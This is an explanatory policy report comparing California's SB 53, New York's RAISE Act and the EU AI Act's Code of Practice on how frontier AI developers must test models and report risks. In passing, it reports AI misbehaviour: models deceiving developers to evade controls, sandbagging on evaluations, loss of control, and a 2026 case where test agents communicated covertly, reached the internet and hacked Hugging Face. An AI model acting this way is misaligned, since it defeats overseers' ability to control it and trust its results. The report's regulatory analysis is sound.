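The bill kept its central idea that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, put it at the July hearing. She said developers would publish the protocols and then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The Assembly passed the final version 59 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

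### The ten matters in a framework

The main duties are in section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
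2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work
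8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out all this
10. managing catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

The section repeatedly uses the word "assess" but never the word "test". An assessment can consist of tests, but it can also be a written argument, such as that a new model is barely more capable than the last one and so can't have crossed a threshold. It would be hard to make that argument convincingly without running any tests, and the leading companies have voluntarily committed to running them, as Wiener's press release on the California State Senate's website noted. But SB 53 requires a developer to run tests only if it has promised them in its own framework.

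The law does not set a minimum quality for any of the ten matters. A developer can choose a high threshold or an easy way of measuring it. It must describe its approach to incorporating outside standards but need not adopt any. The Assembly committee read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside evaluators could comply with the fifth item by disclosing that it doesn't use them.

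SB 53 offers a little protection against an empty framework. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a developer can be fined for failing to publish a compliant one. The attorney general could act against a framework that skipped one of the ten matters, and could probably argue that a single vague sentence doesn't describe an approach. A detailed but weak framework would be much harder to challenge. No California agency can declare it inadequate, whereas the U.S. Department of Agriculture can do that with a meat plant's plan.

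SB 53 requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, which lets the state enforce what would otherwise be voluntary company policy. If a framework commits the developer to a trial with beginners before every release, skipping the trial is a violation. Breaches of precise promises are easier to prove, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer phrases such as "where appropriate". SB 1047 had tried to prevent vague wording by requiring objective and specific commitments, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

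Anthropic supported SB 53 because it expected the law to stop companies from quietly lowering their standards. In a letter the committee quotes, Anthropic warned that competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Under the law, a company can still cut back, but it has to rewrite a public document to do so.

### What developers publish at release

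A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which helps a reader judge whether the model is dangerous.

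Large developers must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. The law encourages but does not require disclosure that meets or exceeds industry best practice.

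A summary can be short, since the law does not require it to include the name of the test, the score, the number of attempts, the margin of error or the distance from the threshold. Nor does the law require a summary of assessments that the developer ran outside its framework. For example, the reporting clause does not clearly cover an alarming result from a new biology test that the framework doesn't mention.

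In SB 53, the legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting. The reports are mandatory but not very standardised, since each developer summarises its own assessments against its own thresholds. "Below our threshold" may therefore mean different things at different companies.

The duty to report incidents does little to fill these gaps. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exception is sensible, because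 otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid testing for deception, but it also means that a developer can discover a serious problem in a test and not have to report it as an incident.

### Models used inside the company

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. It therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. The working group had worried about internal use, because a capable model could deceive its developers or evade their controls before any customer sees it. It noted that rules on biological research also apply inside the laboratory, whether or not anyone releases a product.

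Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another "reasonable schedule" in writing. The law sets no schedule for carrying out the assessments themselves.

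The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. The summaries are now confidential and exempt from California's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The yearly public report that the office must produce from 2027 covers incidents, not internal-use summaries. The office has no power to reject a summary, require a better test or stop the company from using the model. It may learn about a risk well before the public does, but to reduce that risk it would have to persuade the developer or turn to other laws.

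The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected even to this, telling the Assembly committee that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that the office would have to guard them against criminals and foreign adversaries. Their security concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model evades oversight could help someone misuse it, but it's a better reason to store the reports carefully than to withhold them from the state.

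### Changes, redactions and false statements

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets outsiders compare versions and ask why a threshold changed. But the state does not have to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for judging the justification.

The timing leaves some room for abuse. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold could raise the threshold, release the model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. The law does not specify whether a new framework takes effect when the developer adopts it or publishes it. The attorney general could argue that the previously published version still applied on the day of release, and the developer would reply that the law gave it 30 days to publish the change.

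Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. Biological tests are an obvious case for redaction, because the questions a model answered well might help an attacker. SB 1047 would have entitled the attorney general to the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 gives no such right, so the state would have to obtain the full version by other legal means, such as a lawsuit.

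SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

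This ban on false or misleading statements may be the strongest check on the quality of reporting. It covers what developers volunteer as well as what they must publish. It does not apply to silence, however, so a short report is legally safer than a detailed one. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that lies about its model breaks the law but doesn't face the fine.

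### Who can update the law

From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider international and federal thresholds, whether outsiders can verify who the law covers, and the views of academics, companies and others. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

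The department's mandate does not cover the ten matters, the contents of transparency reports or the definition of catastrophic risk. The only substantive rules the Office of Emergency Services can make are ones that let developers meet a comparable federal standard for incident reporting instead of California's. No agency can prescribe a test, set a threshold or require a minimum number of outside evaluators. Cities and counties can't either, because the law overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

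Because SB 53 names no test, it can't become outdated in the way that "poke and sniff" meat inspection did, but this also makes it hard to require better tests as the science improves. If federal experts agreed on a good test for biological risk, California's developers would have to describe how they approach incorporating such standards, but they could decline to run the test unless the legislature amended the law to require it.

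According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Write a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk; assess the model before release or internal use | Describe an approach to assessing dangerous capabilities; follow it |
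| Record that others can replicate | Keep details of tests and results | None; publish summaries |
| Release ban | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None, apart from any promise in the developer's framework |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; only after harm or with an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |

The first row shows the most important difference. Under SB 1047, a court could have examined whether a developer's testing was careful enough, whereas under SB 53 it can examine whether the developer did what it had written down. The legislature seems to have left out a duty of care knowingly, since the law's findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

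Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of results with each release and lets the state seek a fine before anyone is hurt. Business groups complained to the Assembly committee that a paperwork error could cost $1 million, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The final law has no such period, but it ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so a late form should cost much less than a false report about a weapons risk.

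SB 53 has a partial substitute for SB 1047's release ban. If a developer's framework says the developer will not release a model above a certain threshold without stronger safeguards, releasing one anyway would violate the framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the developer wrote the rule and can change it, and SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release.

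### Larkfield under SB 53

Larkfield, the invented company, is a large frontier developer, so it has all the duties described above. When it releases its model, it must publish a summary of its biology assessment and of the result, which fell just below the threshold the company had set.

Larkfield could write that summary in three sentences, stating that it assessed the model's ability to help with biological weapons, that the model did not reach the threshold, and that no outside evaluators took part. This would probably be enough for the biological part of the report. Larkfield could leave out the name of the test, the score and the fact that the result was close. If it did include technical details, it could redact any that might help an attacker.

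Larkfield could not claim that the model was far below the threshold. A statement that the model "poses no significant biological risk" would be harder to judge. Larkfield would argue that it believed the statement and had a passing test result to support it. But if its own scientists had warned that the gap between the result and the threshold was smaller than the test's margin of error, Larkfield would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

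The number of thresholds Larkfield sets affects how much the public learns. The law allows several tiers, so Larkfield could add an early-warning level like the one Google reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that scored just below the main threshold would then cross the lower one, and Larkfield would have to include that in its summary of results. With a single threshold, Larkfield would report that the same model, with the same score, had passed. Larkfield therefore has some reason to set only one threshold.

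The state might still hear about the close result from an employee. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Larkfield may not retaliate against them. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection, so an outside red-teamer who saw the same result would not be protected.

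If Larkfield misled the public, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.3% of what it spent on training. If the attorney general proved three violations, such as an incomplete report, a misleading statement and a failure to follow the framework, the total could reach $3 million, a tenth of the $30 million that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation that caused harm. Larkfield would owe nothing under SB 53 if it had chosen an easy test, described its approach in its framework and summarised the result accurately.

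## What happened to the testing duties in New York's RAISE Act?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. That version required developers to describe their testing in detail, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and hold back any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to replace the text. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text drops all three duties and takes most of its wording from California's SB 53.

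New York lawyers call this a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill she might otherwise veto, and the legislature promptly changes it as she has asked (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The original text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, on 19 March 2026, so it was technically in force for eight days before the replacement postponed the start date.

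### The 2025 version and SB 1047

The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

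Before deploying a model, a developer had to implement a safety and security protocol, a term SB 1047 also used. The protocol had to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for evaluating whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure also had to cover whether the model could evade control, and whether the risk would grow if someone misused or modified the model, gave it more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to build another frontier model. Only asking the finished model a set of virology questions would have left out most of this list.

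New York's clause shares the terms "testing procedure" and "unreasonable risk" with SB 1047's final testing clause. But California required the procedure to take reasonable care to evaluate the risk, and New York left those words out. Its clause required detail but set no standard for the quality of the tests. It also did not directly order developers to run tests. They had to run them because the law required them to implement the protocol, so a developer that described a test and never ran it would have broken the law.

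The bill's clause on records was almost identical to SB 1047's, down to the phrase "as and when reasonably possible". It required a developer to keep details of the "specific tests and test results" it used, so that third parties could replicate the tests. New York's attorney general could ask for the protocol with almost nothing redacted, but the bill gave nobody a similar right to the test records. Outsiders could have repeated the tests only if the developer or a court let them see the details.

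The third clause banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban in *SB 1047* was nearly the same, and both also covered a developer's own use of its model outside training and evaluation.

In New York, the ban partly made up for the missing standard of care. A developer with careless tests might have satisfied the testing clause, but it would still have violated the ban if its model posed an unreasonable risk. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to determine what "unreasonable risk" meant. This is somewhat overstated, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court. But the court would have had little guidance, since New York's bill had no equivalent of SB 1047's four factors for judging a developer's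 conduct.

### What replaced the testing clauses

According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), Hochul's opening proposal replaced the original act with text nearly identical to California's SB 53. The legislature regained some of what the proposal had removed, but none of the three testing duties. The words "test" and "testing" do not appear in the new article, as published by the New York State Senate (2026).

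| | SB 1047, final version | RAISE Act, 2025 version | RAISE Act, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk | Testing procedure, described in detail | Detailed account of how the developer sets thresholds and assesses models against them |
| Test records | Enough detail for others to replicate | Enough detail for others to replicate | Published summaries of assessments and results |
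| Release ban | Yes | Yes | None |
| Attorney general's access to the full plan | On request | On request | No specific right |
| Court order to stop a violation | Yes | Yes | Not provided for |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; only after harm or with an imminent risk | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final text replaces the release ban with a requirement that a developer describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. It doesn't even require a warning in the safety plan, although City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what remains of the ban as a requirement to provide one.

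The new version also adopted SB 53's narrower meaning of "deploy", which excludes use inside the company. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the risk from internal use, but the act no longer forbids that use when the risk is unreasonable.

The 2025 version's honesty rule banned knowing omissions from the required documents, so deliberately leaving an alarming result out of the test record would have been illegal. The 2026 version bans only false or misleading statements, but the state no longer has to prove that the developer knew a statement was false.

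New York's frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical to California's, but New York's legislators negotiated two changes of wording. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" the ten matters in SB 53, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' frameworks and reports as identical.

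The word "handles" probably changes little. "In detail" could matter more, because one of the ten matters is how the developer assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, which is hard to describe in detail without describing the tests. A New York court could therefore reject a single paragraph about "rigorous internal evaluations" that a California court might accept. Each detail a developer adds also becomes a commitment that the state can enforce.

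### "Without adequate specificity"

In her signing memorandum, Hochul complained that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She wrote that she and the legislature had therefore agreed that developers would publish frameworks with "standardized criteria".

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act was vague. It required "appropriate safeguards" and "reasonable protections" and banned "unreasonable risk", but gave no number and named no method for any of them. A company could not learn from the act how many questions to ask its model about viruses, or which answers should cause concern.

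The replacement removes the duties that raised those questions without answering them. Most of its new, precise requirements concern documents. The act now specifies ten headings for a framework, seven basic facts for a transparency report, a deadline in hours for incident reports and the ownership share (5%) at which a private company must name an investor. Developers still set their own criteria under each framework heading.

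The 2026 version does, however, give testers more guidance in two respects. Developers must now explain how they define their capability thresholds. The earlier version did not require thresholds, so a company could have run its tests before deciding whether the results were alarming. The definition of harm is also more specific. For weapons, it now covers "expert-level assistance" from the model, which suggests comparing the model's help with an expert's. The act also now lists cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, where it previously covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

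Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the old protocol and the new framework have much in common, and that the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. That fairly describes the headings, but the framework lacks the duty that came with the old protocol to keep evidence that others could check.

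### What the sponsors won

The act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, presented the bargain as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that legislators had fought back against an industry trying to write its own safety laws and had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was only a first step. Their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists what New York added to California's law: a dedicated office that can make rules, the requirement to give detail, faster and wider incident reporting, and higher fines for repeat violations. It doesn't mention that the act lost its release ban and its requirement to keep test records.

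Berman and Oberfield, partners at a New York law firm, concluded that the RAISE Act does not go substantively further than SB 53. They are nearly right about testing, but the new office could change that.

The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's business names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not cover what its models can do.

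Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. The deadline is unchanged from the 2025 version, and SB 1047 had the same one, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. But the definition of an incident now comes from California and is much narrower than before.

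A case from July 2026 shows how the 2025 and 2026 versions differ. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). Under the 2025 version, a model's acting on its own initiative was reportable if it gave clear evidence of increased risk of critical harm, even during a test in which nobody was hurt. The 2026 version would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk, or if the episode had caused serious harm. OpenAI could plausibly argue that neither was true.

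### Could the new office name a test?

Section 1429 of the act allows the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as making developers send their frameworks to the office. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this broad authority with California, where the responsible agency has no such power.

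A rule ordering every large developer to run the Virology Capabilities Test would be hard to defend. An agency can normally fill in a statute's details but not add duties that the legislature left out, and the legislature removed a testing clause from this act. The act lets the agency create additional requirements only for reporting and publication.

The office would have a stronger case for regulating how developers describe their tests. It could define "in detail" to require that a framework name each test, give the number of attempts and state what result would count as crossing a threshold. It could also require transparency reports to include scores and margins of error. Developers would still choose their own tests, but outsiders could see when a company had picked an easy one.

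It is less clear whether the office could require every developer to publish its score on a named exam. A company would have to run the exam to get a score, so it would argue that the rule is really an order to test. The office could reply that section 1429 allows publication requirements that promote safety and that its list of examples is open-ended. A legally safer rule would let companies either publish the score or state that they had not run the exam, and most might then run it to avoid embarrassment. But nothing in the section suggests that the office could set a maximum score or block a release.

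News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no proposed rule on testing or on what frameworks must contain. The office, now called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), announced its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Its deputy director is Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company. Hochul said then that the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". A rule requiring one would face the same objection as a rule requiring a test, because the act doesn't mention either.

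DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and the unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both bodies may have to work under the threat of a federal challenge to state AI laws.

New York may also develop its own tests. On the day the portal opened, Hochul announced a state centre that will independently test frontier AI systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). DIGIT could refer to the centre's tests in a reporting rule. The RAISE Act does not require developers to let the centre examine their unreleased models.

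### Larkfield under both versions

The 2025 version would have covered Larkfield because the company spent $300 million on training. Larkfield would have had to publish a detailed account of its biology testing, with redactions, and keep a record of the score. A score just below its own threshold would not have protected the company. If the attorney general believed that the model posed an unreasonable risk, she could have asked a court to stop the release before anyone was hurt.

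But she might never have learned how close the result was, because the score belonged in the test record, not the protocol. An employee could have told her, but neither version of the act protects whistleblowers as SB 53 does. Larkfield would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million, or 0.5% of its annual revenue, for a first violation and up to $30 million, or 1.5%, for each later one.

The 2026 version covers Larkfield because of its $2 billion revenue. The three-sentence summary would probably satisfy both California's requirements and New York's transparency report requirement. Larkfield's framework has to be more detailed, so a careful reader might discover that the company relied on an in-house test and ran no trial with beginners. Larkfield could keep the score private unless DIGIT makes a rule about it.

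The maximum penalty for three violations would be $7 million, compared with $70 million under the 2025 version and $3 million in California. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, more than a third of the maximum fine for a first misleading statement about a weapons risk. As in California, Larkfield owes nothing for choosing an easy test if it meets its other duties.

The change from spending to revenue matters more for a start-up. If Larkfield had trained the same model with investors' money and had not yet sold anything, the 2025 version would have applied in full. Under the 2026 version, the company would have to publish basic facts about the model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it would not need a framework or a summary of its risk assessments, and it would not face the attorney general's penalties.

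## How does the EU give content to "state of the art" evaluation?

Unlike the laws of California and New York, the EU AI Act directly orders developers to evaluate their most capable models. It does so in one sentence, and the voluntary Code of Practice explains in 40 pages what a good evaluation involves. The Code sets rules for who does the testing, how much time they get and what they report, but it names no benchmark. European technical standards should eventually replace the Code.

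### The sentence in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market, usually its developer. Providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. As part of this evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming.

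Systemic risk is the EU's counterpart to catastrophic risk. It covers risks that are specific to the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it is much broader and less exact than the American definitions of catastrophic risk.

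"Standardised" and "state of the art" are hard to satisfy together, because agreeing on a standard test takes time and AI testing changes within months. If every developer ran the same virology exam in the same way, the exam would be standardised. But newer models might soon answer nearly every question correctly, and the exam would then do little to distinguish them.

The Act leaves the content of "state of the art" evaluation to other documents. One is a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one, the authorities must presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, companies may rely on a code of practice. A company that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

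### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission had appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who led the safety and security chapter say they drafted it over nine months, with about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

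Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission writes on its help site for the Act that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has a duty to evaluate, but it has to design its own way of meeting Article 55 and defend it to the Commission. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could find that even a signatory had broken the law.

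### Risks that every signatory must examine

The Code lists four risks that a developer must analyse for every model it covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding security holes automatically.
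- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A developer can conclude that one of these risks is low only after doing the analysis. It must also search for other systemic risks, and the Code suggests areas to consider, including public mental health, discrimination, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

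For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One might describe a person with a biology degree who uses the model to obtain and grow a dangerous virus. Another might describe a well-funded group with its own laboratory. The scenario determines what a test has to measure, because the same model could be very useful to the graduate but useless to the group, whose members already know what it can tell them.

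### Beyond best practice

Developers must use evaluation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at the time.

The EU standard is stricter than SB 1047's comparison with competitors' plans, under which a developer could have defended a mediocre test by pointing out that everyone else used it. In the EU, a developer who made that argument would show at most that the test was best practice. If university researchers had published a clearly better method, a signatory might have to use it even if no other company did.

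The Code doesn't specify who decides where the forefront is. Researchers disagree about which tests are best, and a method from a paper published last week may not work on a new model. The AI Office would form a view, the company would contest it, and the EU's courts could make the final decision. The Code also allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a company wouldn't need to run an expensive trial with beginners for a model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work.

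The measure on model evaluations gives examples of methods: question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, trials of how much a model helps people, and substitute tests for classified material. A developer may leave any of these out if the rest are appropriate for the model and the risk. However, the Code requires every evaluation programme to include open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of questions and look for unexpected behaviour, so a developer that ran only multiple-choice exams would breach it.

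### How good the tests must be

An appendix to the Code sets three quality requirements for evaluations. One is internal validity, which means the result is accurate in the setting where the testers obtained it. The Code's suggestions for this include using large enough samples, repeating tests under different conditions and keeping the test questions out of the model's training data. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well only because it has memorised the answers.

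External validity means that a test's result is a fair guide to what would happen outside the test. Knowledge exams are weak on this point, as the laboratory trial with beginners suggested. The Code doesn't forbid such exams, but it suggests that developers document how a test differs from the real world. That would make it harder to present an exam score as a measure of what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

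Reproducibility means other people can get the same result from the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show this by having an independent party repeat the test or by securely giving the AI Office enough of its materials. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act had similar requirements for test records.

Even an accurate and repeatable test can understate what a model can do. The Code requires developers to use "model elicitation", which means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who misuse the model in the developer's own scenarios. If a scenario involves criminals who retrain a stolen model, testing the model through an ordinary chat window isn't enough.

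Refusals can also make a model appear to know less than it does, because a model that declines to answer a question about viruses usually scores zero on it. The Code therefore requires developers to give their testers suitable access, which may include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also provide enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the score. Testers separately measure how well the safeguards hold up under attack. A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to keep this risk low.

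The appendix is unusually specific about staff and time. It suggests that testers should have a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, have designed a published evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most risks with most methods. A developer that gave its testers only a few days would have to explain why that was enough.

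The chapter's rules on protecting models from theft are more prescriptive. They mention multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security and a named protocol for network access, although a developer may use an alternative that achieves the same aim. Security engineers have used these techniques for years, whereas testing AI models for dangerous abilities is much newer. The drafters seem to have prescribed a method only where a settled one existed, which fits Coglianese and Lazer's view that prescriptive rules suit stable technology.

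### Outside evaluators

Developers must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test their models. An external evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or in its operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code doesn't ban developers from paying evaluators, but it is less clear whether a small firm that earns half its income from one AI company would count as financially independent.

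One of two exceptions lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could abuse this exception by offering unattractive terms and reporting that nobody suitable had applied. But it has to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, which may know several groups that would have taken the job.

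The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The exception doesn't apply if the developer foresees a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or knows of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. The first draft of SB 1047 had a similar clause, but it could have excused a developer from the whole testing duty. The Code's exception removes the external evaluation and some related duties, but the developer still has to assess the model.

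A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk assessment. This may leave a gap if a developer releases five models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, and compares each with its predecessor. Every step might look minor even though the fifth model is noticeably more dangerous than the first. The Code reduces this problem by requiring a wide safety margin in these comparisons. A rule that the reference model must itself have had an external evaluation would remove the problem.

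After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again unless the model is similarly safe. Developers may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. SB 53 has no such safe harbour.

### From test result to release decision

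The developer defines its own capability thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers". They must be measurable, and at least one for each of the four listed risks must lie above the model's current level. The developer must also justify why its thresholds keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin for errors in its tests, future improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

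Developers explain all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. The office may give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to deliver the full report if the developer sends an interim version first. The report must contain all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe the tests, the scoring and the elicitation methods. It must compare the model's scores with human scores where possible and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

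Reading the samples is a useful check that takes little effort. A table may show that a model failed 80% of its biology tasks, while the samples show that it refused half of them or ran out of time. If five samples are too few to tell, the AI Office can ask for more.

Developers must send the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. But they publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from it. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of results but doesn't automatically give any authority the details.

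### Where benchmarks have legal force

Article 51 of the Act names benchmarks as one way to judge whether a model has systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify, so a developer normally only has to check its computing records. The developer can still argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

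The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include benchmarks and evaluations, the training data, and the number of users. They also include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the excerpt of the law in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The Commission may update the benchmarks and indicators without new legislation.

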